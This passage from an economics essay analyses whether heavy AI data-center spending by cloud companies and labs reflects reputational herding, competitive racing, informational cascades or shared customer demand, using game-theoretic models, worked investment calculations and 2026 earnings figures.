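Keynes's remark is slightly too strong for this example. A manager who stays out of an investment that fails has succeeded unconventionally, and she ends up at 53%, compared with 46% if she had failed along with the others. But if able managers are right only 70% of the time, the order reverses, to 47% for being right alone and 53% for being wrong together. The remark is therefore true where even able people are often wrong, as may well be the case in forecasting the demand for AI several years ahead.

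Slow results also encourage copying. Observers can compare companies' guidance immediately, but it takes years to find out whether a data center was a good investment. In the example, before the result is known, observers think a manager who agreed with her peer has a 60% chance of being able, compared with 33% for one who disagreed. An executive whose board will review her next year may care more about that early judgment than about her reputation in 2030.

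### Whether able managers must make the same mistakes

The conclusion changes if able managers' signals are independent of each other. Suppose each able manager is still right 80% of the time. A manager who was wrong is then able with probability 29%, whether or not others were wrong too, and one who was right is able with probability 62%. When the evidence is evenly balanced, her average probability of being able is 45% whether she builds or stays out. Being wrong along with others no longer protects her reputation, so she has no reason to copy them. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires able managers' errors to be at least partly correlated.

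Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this conclusion depends on a coincidence, which in the example is that strong and weak demand are equally likely. If the chance of strong demand is instead 60% and able managers' signals are independent, the rival's good signal and her bad one cancel out, leaving the chance at 60%. Building then gives her an expected reputation of 48%, and staying out gives her 42%. She copies the rival because building is more likely to prove right, even though failing alongside the rival would be no better for her than failing alone.

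Whether her shareholders suffer depends on the size of the possible loss. With a possible gain of $10 billion and a possible loss of $12 billion, building at those odds earns $1.2 billion on average, so she is right to build. If the possible loss is $20 billion, building loses $2 billion on average. She still builds, because employers in the model reward her for being right more often and don't count how much each mistake costs.

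Ottaviani and Sørensen saw their result as a strength of the theory, because herding no longer depends on the special assumption that able managers make the same mistakes. However, the result also separates two motives for copying that are easy to confuse. Someone who copies because she wants to be right would happily act alone if the odds favored it. Others copy because failing alone would hurt them more than failing together, and explaining that motive still requires the assumption about shared mistakes.

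That condition is more plausible in frontier AI than in most industries. All the frontier labs are counting on more computing to keep producing better models that customers will pay for. If that proved false, many able executives would be wrong at the same time and for the same reason. A board could reasonably conclude that making the same bet was not a sign of incompetence.

The model's assumption that managers don't care about profit is weaker. Since building costs the manager nothing, her decision matters only as a signal, and what it signals depends on what observers expect. In the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda points out that the second manager could just as well always do the opposite of the first. Observers who expected this would learn as little about her as if she always copied. Scharfstein and Stein arrive at copying by assuming that managers settle on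 whichever pattern is better for shareholders.

Giving the executive a stake in the company removes some of this arbitrariness but also makes herding less likely. In the first example, copying loses shareholders $1 billion on average and saves her from a fall in reputation of about 17 percentage points, from 50% to 33%. If she owns 1% of the company, copying costs her $10 million, so she will do it only if being thought certainly able, rather than certainly not, is worth more than $60 million to her. For a founder who owns 10%, the figure is $600 million. Reputational herding is therefore more plausible for a hired chief executive with a modest shareholding, if her board would punish her for being wrong.

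### Executives who gain by standing apart

Real executives also have some idea of how good they are. Trueman (1994), in a study of stock analysts' forecasts, pointed out that people who know their own ability want to distinguish themselves from others. Ottaviani and Sørensen worked out how confident managers who only partly know their ability must be to go against a rival's decision. With the numbers from the worked example, an executive will follow her own signal over the rival's decision if she thinks the chance that she is able is above 67%. If able managers' signals are independent, the threshold is 55%. Correlated errors therefore keep executives in the herd when their confidence is between 55% and 67%.

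Once confident executives start to disagree with rivals who moved first, disagreement begins to look like a sign of confidence. Some less confident executives then contradict a rival even when the evidence on balance favors the rival's choice, hoping to pass for confident ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding". Like herding, it wastes information, because these executives would serve their shareholders better by following the rival.

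Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and Anti-Herding*, reached a similar result without assuming that managers know their own ability. In their model, a manager is worth more to employers if she is the only able one available. In the worked example, she has a one-in-five chance of being the only able manager if she agrees with her rival, and a one-in-three chance if she disagrees. A manager with a bad signal will stay out if being the only able manager is worth more than about 2.5 times as much as being one of two able managers. If it is worth more than about 11 times as much, she will stay out even with a good signal, to differ from her rival.

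These models are a serious problem for the claim that frontier lab founders are herding. Someone who became famous by backing large AI models early has good reason to be confident, and the rewards for being the only one to predict a crash would be large. Anti-herding also implies that some executives would conspicuously refuse to spend, whether or not their information supports it. If nearly all the main firms move in the same direction, either the reward for acting differently is too small to matter or something else is leading them to act alike.

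### Being measured against the industry

Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, gave a different reason why executives stick to what their industry is doing. In his model, managers face relative performance evaluation: their boards compare them with peers instead of looking at results alone. This is sensible because it removes luck that the whole industry shares, but it works well only for a manager who is doing what her peers are doing.

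Suppose the return on AI data centers can move up or down by 20 percentage points with the market, while an executive's skill adds or subtracts five. If everyone builds data centers, her board can subtract her peers' average return and see her skill fairly clearly. If she instead spends the money on making existing models cheaper to run, her return depends on different luck. Her board can't use her peers' returns to subtract that luck, so she might look incompetent after a bad year even if she made good decisions.

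Suppose a board fires its manager when its estimate of her ability falls below some level. If she is currently safe, she doesn't want this extra uncertainty. Zwiebel showed that she may turn down a new strategy even when it is better than the standard one. Managers with outstanding reputations can try it because one bad result won't get them fired. Managers who are about to lose their jobs may also try it, since only a lucky result would save them. Managers in between do what the rest of the industry does.

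In Scharfstein and Stein's model, copying hides what the executive knew, whereas in Zwiebel's, a competent executive copies so that her board can judge her more accurately. She can do this without thinking that her rivals are right, or expecting them to share the blame if they are wrong. Zwiebel's account also seems a better fit for an industry where every company is spending but on somewhat different things, because the shared market makes the comparison possible. If it is right, any company that breaks away will have either a very secure leader or a desperate one.

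### Copying for information

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how many sensible people in a row can make the same mistake when they copy others in the belief that those others know something they don't.

Suppose several executives decide in turn whether to build. Strong and weak demand are equally likely at the start, and each executive has a private forecast of demand that is right 65% of the time. The gain from building if demand is strong equals the loss if it is weak. Each executive wants only to maximize her company's profit, so she builds if she thinks strong demand is more likely than weak. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own forecast.

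The first two executives have good forecasts and build. The third has a bad forecast, but she can infer that the first two were good. Her own cancels one of them, which leaves a 65% chance of strong demand, so she builds too. The fourth knows that the third would have built with either forecast, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was in and also builds whatever his forecast. This is an informational cascade. Even if 20 companies build, their decisions reveal only the first two forecasts. With these numbers, a cascade leads to the wrong choice about 22% of the time.

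New public information easily breaks a cascade. Suppose that after 20 companies have built, a public report that is right 70% of the time indicates weak demand. Before the report, everyone put the chance of strong demand at 78%, based on the two forecasts. The report lowers it to 60%. The next executive with a bad forecast puts it at 44% and stays out, even though 20 companies have built. She would have copied them only for their information, so she isn't embarrassed to differ from them.

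The same report might not change the mind of the executive who is protecting her reputation. In Scharfstein and Stein's setting, with a bad signal and correlated errors, the report lowers her estimate of the chance of strong demand from 50% to 30%. If observers take each decision to reveal a signal, building gives her an expected reputation of 52%, and staying out gives her 41%. She still builds, although with the original gain and loss, building loses her shareholders an average of $5.4 billion. She would stay out only if the chance of strong demand fell below about 12%, because a failure she shares with the rival doesn't hurt her reputation much.

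A reputational herd can survive a lot of bad news, but it may then break up quickly. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev) models managers who put off closing bad projects because closing one would damage their reputations. When a shock to the whole industry forces some projects to close, managers whose own projects are bad enough close theirs too, using the shock as cover even if it didn't affect their projects. The prospect of this cover gives managers another reason to wait. If AI companies faced a shortage of credit or electricity, executives who had long doubted their own plans might all cut them in the same quarter and blame the shortage.

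Cascades are a less convincing explanation for AI spending over several years. In the standard model, executives choose only between building and not building. Lee (1993) showed that cascades can disappear when people choose from a continuous range of amounts, because each choice reveals some of what the person knows. Capital spending can be any amount, so a doubtful executive can show her doubts by spending less. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed that wrong cascades can't last if somebody may eventually get a private signal strong enough to outweigh everything that came before. Such a signal could well come from a large cloud company's data on its own customers' usage. Copying others for their information makes more sense for a company that is new to the business and has no such data.

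### Who says that AI spending is herding

Several writers have applied the idea of herding to AI, but most don't claim that the executives who buy the computing are protecting their reputations. The Sun Malaysia's *AI investment bubble inflated by trio of dilemmas*, a 2025 column by Edward Chancellor of Reuters Breakingviews, comes closest, but its reputational argument is about professional investors. If fund managers avoid AI shares and prices keep rising, they will do far worse than the market and may lose clients. If they buy, they may suffer large losses at some unknown date. Keynes made a similar argument about investors who answer to a committee rather than to clients.

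Chancellor explained the technology companies' own spending differently. AI may undermine their existing businesses, so they feel they have to invest in it, and a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose customers to those that do. He compared them to the European phone companies that overpaid for 3G licenses around 2000. As evidence, he quoted Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk for the company than overinvesting. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same in 2025, though he accepted that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars.

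Both men were talking about risks to their companies, so at face value they were describing a race. That is only weak evidence against reputational herding, because an executive protecting his own position would be unlikely to admit it and could use the same words. But a herding explanation requires some sign that the executive privately expects to lose money. Zuckerberg's acceptance that Meta might misspend a fortune isn't such a sign, because a bet that may well fail can still be worth making.

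Hoffman (2026) argued in *AI turns Wall Street into a herd* that people on Wall Street normally gain prestige by making money in ways that others don't, and that AI is changing this. Her example was a $500 billion Nvidia consortium that included Apollo, Blackstone and KKR, investment firms that ordinarily compete. If being different no longer brings prestige, the reward for anti-herding has shrunk, at least for the people who supply the money.

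Herding among investors could in turn affect executives. Brandenburger and Polak (1996), in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, showed that managers who care about their current share price may choose what the stock market favors, even when they have better information. This can happen no matter how many informed companies face the same decision, and it wastes more information than herding among companies that maximize profits. Chancellor reported that the market was adding more than a dollar of value for each extra dollar of AI investment. After Oracle forecast $144 billion of cloud infrastructure revenue by 2030, its shares rose 36% in a day, adding about $250 billion to its value.

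An executive who responds to such rewards is doing what investors want, not acting out of fear of being wrong alone. She would do it even if no rival had built anything. Her behavior would look much like reputational herding as long as investors wanted every company to spend, but it would change as soon as they wanted something else.

The day after her column about Wall Street, Hoffman argued in *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them* that the largest cloud companies were spending ruinously and spreading inflation well beyond Silicon Valley. If she is right that only shareholders can stop the overspending, executives' interests must differ from those of the companies' owners, as they do in every model of reputational herding. But executives might also overspend because they enjoy running larger companies or are too optimistic.

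In early 2026, Dubach argued in *AI Capex Arms Race* that competitive fear keeps companies spending when the returns are doubtful. He wrote that slowing down is a bet that AI will matter less than rivals believe, and most boards don't want to make that bet. This is mainly an argument about a race, but his historical comparison fits copying for information better. In the 1990s, telecom companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable, partly because of a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The researcher Andrew Odlyzko traced the claim to misleading statements by WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNET, and found that traffic was doubling about once a year. By 2001, companies were using only 5% of the fiber they had installed. Executives who believed the false figure could have overbuilt even if they didn't care about their reputations.

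Dubach also quoted a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that limits the reputational explanation. In February 2026, Amodei said that if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and got only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Sharing the blame may help a hired manager find her next job, but it doesn't help a lab pay its bills. A company like Alphabet can survive a very expensive mistake, so its executives are more likely to keep their jobs afterwards and still have reputations to protect there.

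Loizos Heracleous, a professor of strategy, described the spending as "a collective act of conviction" in Warwick Business School's *The biggest bet in history*. He argued that leaders of the biggest companies believe whoever cuts spending first will lose, and that they act on conviction, ego and ideology and do the financial analysis later, if at all. People who share a conviction can behave like a herd, but if they sincerely believe the spending will pay off, they aren't going against their own information. Such an executive would keep building even if her board promised never to blame her.

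Many people use "fear of missing out" even more loosely. Jon Gill, a partner at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, told Computer Weekly that it was driving AI activity, by which he meant the unprecedented sums people were investing. *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that in IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits. They also said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected.

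Those executives mostly run companies that buy AI. It is unclear from their answers whether they feared for their companies or for themselves, but either way their fear leads them to place orders with the frontier labs and cloud companies.

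## The case that firms are responding to the same demand

A bank that buys more AI because it fears falling behind is still a paying customer for its cloud supplier. The supplier can decide how much to build by counting such customers, regardless of what its rivals do or who would be blamed for a mistake. The common-demand explanation is that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are all spending more because each has more orders than it can fill.

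### When a data center is worth building

Under the ordinary investment rule, a company builds when the revenue it expects, after running costs, is worth more than the upfront cost. It has to discount later revenue, because money that arrives in *t* years is worth only 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ as much today, where *r* is the return the company could earn elsewhere at similar risk. If a data center costs *C* and its chips last *T* years, its net gain in today's money is

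the sum of (*p* × *u* × *H* − *c*)/(1 + *r*)ᵗ over years 1 to *T*, minus *C*.

Here *p* is the price of using one chip for an hour, *H* is the number of chip-hours available in a year, *u* is utilization (the share of those hours that customers pay for) and *c* is the yearly running cost.

Suppose the chief executive with the $50 billion decision works through the numbers for a data center a thousandth of the size. For illustration, assume it costs $50 million and holds 500 chips, which last six years. She charges $4 per chip-hour, and customers pay for 80% of the hours. Running costs are $2 million a year, and the discount rate is 10%. Her revenue is $14.0 million a year, near the middle of the range that Cape Fear Advisors found in five-year contracts, scaled down to this size. After running costs, she keeps $12.0 million a year, which over six years is worth $52.3 million today. That is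 $2.3 million more than the data center costs, so she should build it.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Worse case | Result | Better case | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware life (6 years) | 4 years | Loses $11.9 million | 8 years | Gains $14.1 million |
| Utilization (80%) | 60% | Loses $12.9 million | 100% | Gains $17.6 million |
| Price per chip-hour ($4) | $3 | Loses $12.9 million | $5 | Gains $17.6 million |

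She breaks even at $3.85 an hour, so a price cut of 4% would wipe out her gain. A weak market would probably also hurt her in several ways at once. At $3 an hour, 60% and four years, she would lose $31.3 million of her $50 million.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described a similar calculation to investors in July 2026, as Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. He said servers and networking equipment break even in less than three years and customers usually sign up for AI capacity for at least five. The data center itself can earn money for more than 30 years, through five or six generations of servers.

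The small data center roughly fits his description. If equipment makes up 65% of the cost, as in Alphabet's recent spending, the equipment pays for itself in 2.7 years. But the whole project only just earns its 10%, so a quick payback on servers doesn't prove that a data center is a good investment. Jassy's point about buildings helps more, because her gain would rise to $9.1 million if the building and its power connection were still worth $12 million when the first chips wore out. A five-year contract at her price would be worth $45.5 million after running costs, leaving only $4.5 million of the cost to recover later.

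A rival's plans affect this calculation only through the price and the utilization. If he also builds, the extra capacity may lower both, which would give her a reason to build less.

### Orders, revenue and shortages

The best evidence for this view is the contracted backlog, the value of what customers have signed up for but not yet received. Microsoft's was $677 billion on September 30, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%*, 2026), up from $392 billion a year earlier (Microsoft, *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*). Alphabet's was $567.7 billion on the same date (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). Google Cloud, which accounts for most of it, had a backlog of $155 billion a year before (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a backlog of $578 billion, more than double the year before (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026).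 That is about three years of AWS's sales at the current rate.

Revenue is growing quickly too. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's sales rose 39% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew 48% to $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Google Cloud grew 103% to $30.7 billion, though some of the growth came from selling systems built on its TPU chips, in addition to renting them out (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

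All three companies said demand was exceeding supply. Jassy said in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that customers had booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027 by October. *Alphabet 2Q26* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that demand was outpacing Alphabet's capacity in July. Microsoft told investors that it had added 88 data centers in the year to June 2026 in response to accelerating demand.

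The cloud businesses are very profitable, which suggests they aren't creating the shortage by selling capacity below cost. Data centers that sold out at such prices wouldn't be worth building. AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion a year later, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Google Cloud kept 36.2% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Alphabet's shares still fell more than 11% after those results, partly because it was spending more cash than it brought in. The analyst Luke Lango said that Alphabet had "a 'how do we pay for it' problem", and that customers clearly wanted what it was building.

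Jassy's forecast for AI models also counts against the idea of a simple race. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports his prediction that within two to three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads. Amazon sells access to many companies' models through Bedrock, so it could do well whichever lab led. It plans to spend more in 2026 than any other hyperscaler, even though its chief executive doesn't expect the best model to take the whole market.

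He also said that inference, which means running finished models for users rather than training new ones, accounts for "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. Much of the computing Amazon sells for AI therefore meets demand for products that already exist.

### How much of the demand comes from two labs

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the AI computing contracts in AIStockWire's tally. If they also account for most of the large order backlogs at three hyperscalers, all three may be relying on the same two customers.

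One customer may account for most of the growth in Microsoft's backlog. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's backlog grew by $285 billion from the end of September 2025 to the end of September 2026. The OpenAI contract equals 88% of that increase, although the comparison is rough because Microsoft also signed other contracts and delivered on old ones.

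OpenAI accounts for a smaller share of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as Prior (2026) reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That includes a share of OpenAI's own sales, so some of the money came from OpenAI's customers. In the following quarter the figure was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. An estimate that Corden (2026) described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%.

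Even if all $10 billion counted as Azure revenue, Azure would have earned $23.2 billion from other customers, slightly more than it earned from all its customers, including OpenAI, a year earlier. Demand from other customers is large, but we can't tell from these figures how fast it is growing.

Amazon's figures suggest that ordinary cloud services are growing too. In July 2026, AWS was bringing in revenue at a rate of $169 billion a year, about $46 billion more than a year before. Amazon's AI business was bringing in more than $25 billion a year, and even if all of that were new, it would explain only a little over half of the growth. But Jassy says AI customers also buy more storage and ordinary computing, so some of the rest probably depends on AI as well.

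Many buyers have no financial ties to the sellers. Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Customers already using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses, more than quadrupled their spending over the same period. Current revenue is therefore good evidence that firms are responding to the same demand. The backlog, which justifies most of the new construction, is weaker evidence.

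### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer that then uses it to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends the $10 billion on the company's computing. If the cloud company has Google Cloud's profit margin, supplying that computing costs it $6.4 billion. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $3.6 billion of profit, but no outside money has come in. It has spent $6.4 billion in exchange for shares, and if the shares turn out to be worthless, it has lost that money.

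Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI has this structure. It gave Microsoft a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth $135 billion, and committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of Azure services, Parameter reported.

But Microsoft's money could pay for only about 5% of the contract. Microsoft said at the time that its investment in OpenAI had grown roughly tenfold, which implies that it had put in about $13.5 billion. OpenAI will have to get most of the rest from sales, lenders and other investors. Whether the demand is real depends mainly on how much OpenAI's customers will pay.

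Suppliers can support their customers without giving them cash. A $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, makes up only 3% of Alphabet's backlog. But Alphabet has also provided $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. If the tenants of those data centers can't pay, Google may have to make the payments instead.

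Finance experts disagree about how dangerous this is. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Darrell Duffie of Stanford said that the ties between funders and recipients increase fragility but aren't necessarily inefficient. Campbell Harvey of Duke compared them with the financing that telecom equipment makers Lucent and Nortel gave their own customers in 1999, but noted that Nvidia's financing is small relative to its cash flows. Jonathan Parker of MIT thought that lending by chip suppliers could even protect the wider economy by keeping losses away from banks and pension funds.

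The Nvidia consortium described in Hoffman's column on herding plans to lend to Nvidia's customers. IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments*, a blog post researched with an AI tool, treats the plan as a warning sign because companies with predictable revenue should be able to borrow without their supplier's help. That inference is reasonable for the weaker borrowers, since Nvidia said that some of its customers were struggling to get financing. But lenders may also be cautious because they have little experience with loans backed by AI chips.

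A cloud company that fills a large order from a lab it partly owns is betting on that lab's future sales. The bet may be a good one, and several companies could make it independently. If the lab is racing other labs, however, common demand explains why the cloud company builds the data center but not why the lab asked for it.

### Falling prices and short chip lives

Even real demand may not be profitable. Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in the third quarter of 2026 as it did a year earlier. Fortune 500 companies increased their spending sevenfold. If their use grew at the same rate as everyone else's, they paid about 60% less per token.

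Lower token prices don't necessarily hurt a data center, because its revenue depends on how much each chip earns per hour. If the price per token halves and better software lets each chip produce twice as many tokens, the chip earns as much as before. Meta expects to make its AI system, Muse, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Fitzgerald. But at ten times the efficiency, the same amount of use would need only a tenth of the chips. If use doesn't grow as fast as efficiency, some chips will sit idle and the price of a chip-hour will fall. In the small data center, a 10% annual fall in that price would turn the $2.3 million gain into a loss of $9.7 million.

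Long contracts pass this risk to the labs, which may not be able to bear it. IEEE ComSoc Techblog argues that labs could lose customers to cheaper models if they charge too much, but fail to cover their costs if they charge too little. The many comparable models that Jassy predicts would benefit a company that sells access to all of them, but they would make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to raise prices, and Amazon is counting on both labs to honor large contracts.

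Critics also doubt that chips will stay useful for six years when better ones keep arriving. A shorter life would lower reported profits as well as returns. Spreading the cost of the small data center's equipment over six years and its building over 25 gives an operating margin of about 42%. Spreading the equipment's cost over four years instead lowers the margin to 23%, without changing cash flow in those years. The cloud companies' high margins are therefore weaker evidence of good returns than they seem, because they depend partly on how long the companies assume the chips will last.

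Nvidia's Huang replies that customers can use its chips for many kinds of work and that software updates extend their useful lives. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Nvidia's own new chips make the old ones less attractive. The shortage is a better answer for now, because a customer who can't get the newest chip will rent an older one, and a five-year contract brings in revenue even after newer ones outperform it. But both answers depend on strong demand. If customers wanted less computing, they would probably give up the oldest chips first, at the same time as the contracts with the labs became harder to enforce.

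### Timing and the fear of building too little

Shared demand explains well why the hyperscalers raise their spending at similar times. Higher prices for memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, and its rivals buy similar components. Amazon has also planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters. When two companies announce increases in the same week, both may be carrying out plans they made long before.

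Shared demand explains less of Meta's spending. Meta told investors that Muse would become profitable once it cost less to run and brought in enough revenue, so Meta is building ahead of demand that it still has to create.

The demand explanation also has difficulty with executives who say, like Alphabet's Pichai, that building too little is the greater risk. Suppose customers arrive late at the small data center and the chips stand idle for the first year. At $4 an hour, building too much is the greater risk, because the project loses $10.4 million, while not building would have missed a gain of only $2.3 million even if customers had arrived on time. At $5 an hour, the project gains $1.7 million despite the idle year, and not building could miss a gain of $17.6 million. An executive who expects high prices can therefore agree with Pichai without considering rivals. One who expects thin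 margins and still agrees must be counting something else, such as customers who would leave for good or damage to her own standing.

According to 鲍, Jassy told investors in October 2026 that Amazon had to invest to keep its leading position, while also saying that it had more orders than it could fill.

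## How racing, herding and shared demand can be told apart

Jassy's remarks to investors fit both shared demand and a race. He could also fear that cutting back alone would make him look bad, a motive no chief executive would volunteer. Amazon's published spending could be the same under all three explanations. Alphabet and Microsoft raised their spending at the same time, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right, for reasons that economists studying schools and neighborhoods worked out decades ago.

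### The reflection problem

Manski (1993) called this difficulty the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. A researcher who sees the members of a group behave alike may want to know whether the group's average behavior influences each member, but that average is made up of the members' own behavior. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about mirrors and saw a person and their reflection move together couldn't tell which was causing the other to move.

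In Manski's example, a teenager might leave school because her classmates are leaving, because of the kind of families they come from, or because they all attend the same bad school. Similarly, a cloud company might build because its rivals are building, because its rivals have strong AI models, or because they all serve the same customers.

Suppose four cloud companies each receive $10 billion of new orders and each raise their capital spending by $20 billion. If each company adds *d* dollars of spending for every dollar of its own new orders, and *m* dollars for every dollar by which the group's average spending rises, the average increase is 10*d*/(1 − *m*) billion dollars. Many combinations of *d* and *m* produce the same $20 billion, including *d* = 2 with *m* = 0 and *d* = 1 with *m* = 0.5.

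| Response to own orders (*d*) | Response to the group (*m*) | Increase at each company | Fall in the group's total if a problem at one company takes $10 billion off its plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 0 | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | $20 billion | $50 billion |

Past spending cannot show which of these rows applies. The difference would matter a great deal to a government considering restraining one company, because in the last row the other companies would make most of the cuts.

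The three cases would be easier to tell apart if one company got no new orders. If orders rose at only three of the four companies, the fourth would spend nothing extra in the first case, $7.5 billion in the second and $12 billion in the third. Manski showed that such comparisons can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of demand if every company in a group faces the same demand, or if average demand is the same in every group.

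He also found that a researcher has to know beforehand whom each member watches, because behavior alone does not reveal this and a wrong guess can fit the data perfectly. Meta could be watching the cloud companies, the frontier labs or the firms that compete with it for advertising, and it isn't obvious which.

Knowing who moved first is of limited help. Manski pointed out that researchers can use timing only if they know how long influence takes to have an effect, and that they rarely had evidence of this. For example, Amazon plans its capital spending so far ahead that its response to an increase by Microsoft might not show up until two years later.

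### A rule with three terms

To look for better evidence, it helps to write down what an executive would be weighing. Suppose she builds a data center when

*S* + *G* + *B* > *C*.

*C* is the cost. *S* is the stand-alone return, or what the data center would earn after running costs if she ignored her rivals. *G* is the competitive gain from matching them, such as keeping customers who would otherwise leave. *B* is the blame she avoids by doing what they do.

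The blame falls on her, while the other three terms are the company's money, so *B* needs converting. If she owns a share *w* of the company, each dollar it loses costs her only *w* dollars. If being the only one to miss out would cost her *b* personally, then *B* = *b*/*w*. An executive who owns 0.1% of her company and would give up $5 million to avoid that embarrassment will behave as if matching her rivals were worth $5 billion to the company. For someone who owns 10%, the same embarrassment counts for only $50 million. (This leaves out salary and bonuses, which may also depend on how the investment turns out.)

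For the chief executive with the $50 billion decision, suppose that *S* is $44 billion, *G* is $4 billion and *B* is $5 billion. The total is $53 billion, so she builds. She would not build if either the competitive gain or the fear of blame were missing, so neither alone explains her decision. Her shareholders lose $2 billion, because *S* and *G* together fall short of the cost. If *S* were $47 billion, she would fear blame just as much, but the data center would be worth building anyway. Evidence that executives worry about their reputations is therefore not enough to show that they are herding.

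Company accounts don't separate *S* from *G*, because they record revenue from a customer who nearly left like any other revenue. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the hyperscalers' spending as partly defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose customers and partnerships with AI labs. It adds that defensive spending can still destroy value.

A rival's decision can also change *S*. If he seems to know something she doesn't, she may raise her estimate of demand, and if he floods the market with capacity, she should lower it. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003) likewise treats learning from others as separate from effects on payoffs and on reputation. Any list of predictions therefore needs a separate entry for informational cascades.

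### What each motive predicts

Most outsiders will never see a company's private estimates of these terms, but they can look for events that change only one term.

| Question | Shared demand | Strategic race | Reputational herding | Copying for information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does a company follow? | Its own customers | Competitors for the same customers | Companies that its board and investors compare it with | Companies that seem better informed |
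| How does spending that outsiders can't see behave? | It moves with visible spending | It moves with visible spending, or faster where secrecy helps | It lags behind visible spending | It moves with visible spending |
| What if a rival cuts for reasons of its own? | No change, or a small increase | An increase, no change or a cut, depending on the payoffs | A cut becomes safer | Little change if the reason is public |
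| What if the executive's job becomes more secure? | No change | No change | She relies more on her own forecast | No change |
| What if public doubts about returns spread, but her own orders hold up? | No change | A cut if the prize looks smaller | Little change until a prominent peer cuts, then a sudden cut | A prompt cut |

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are little help with the first question, because they compete with one another and investors also compare them. Meta is more useful because it competes with OpenAI and Google over AI models, while investors often discuss its capital spending alongside that of Amazon and Microsoft, which build data centers largely to sell computing to other businesses. If Meta's budget followed Amazon's more closely than OpenAI's, that would suggest herding.

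Hidden spending is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because a gap between visible and hidden spending would fit both reputational herding and pre-emption. An executive who mainly wanted to look committed would announce a large total and be slower to fund things that nobody measures. A company trying to scare off a rival would also favor visible spending, because the rival has to see what it is building.

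Gan's model of competing labs suggests a sharper test for racing. If every lab published its discoveries about AI capabilities at once, no lab could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Publication would not reduce an executive's fear of blame, so it should not slow labs that are herding.

Outsiders would most like to see how a company responds when a rival cuts spending, but they may learn less from it than they hope. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, building is worth 1 more than postponing whatever the rival does, so the rival's cut wouldn't change the company's choice. In the stag hunt, the company would stop building too. In the contest among four firms for a $3 trillion prize, if one rival halved its budget, the company would do best to raise its own by about 15%. If the company did cut after its rival, that would be evidence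 against shared demand, provided the rival had cut for reasons of its own. But it wouldn't distinguish herding from a race with stag-hunt payoffs.

Job security is a cleaner test, because neither customers nor competitors care whether a chief executive is about to lose her job.

### Following other companies

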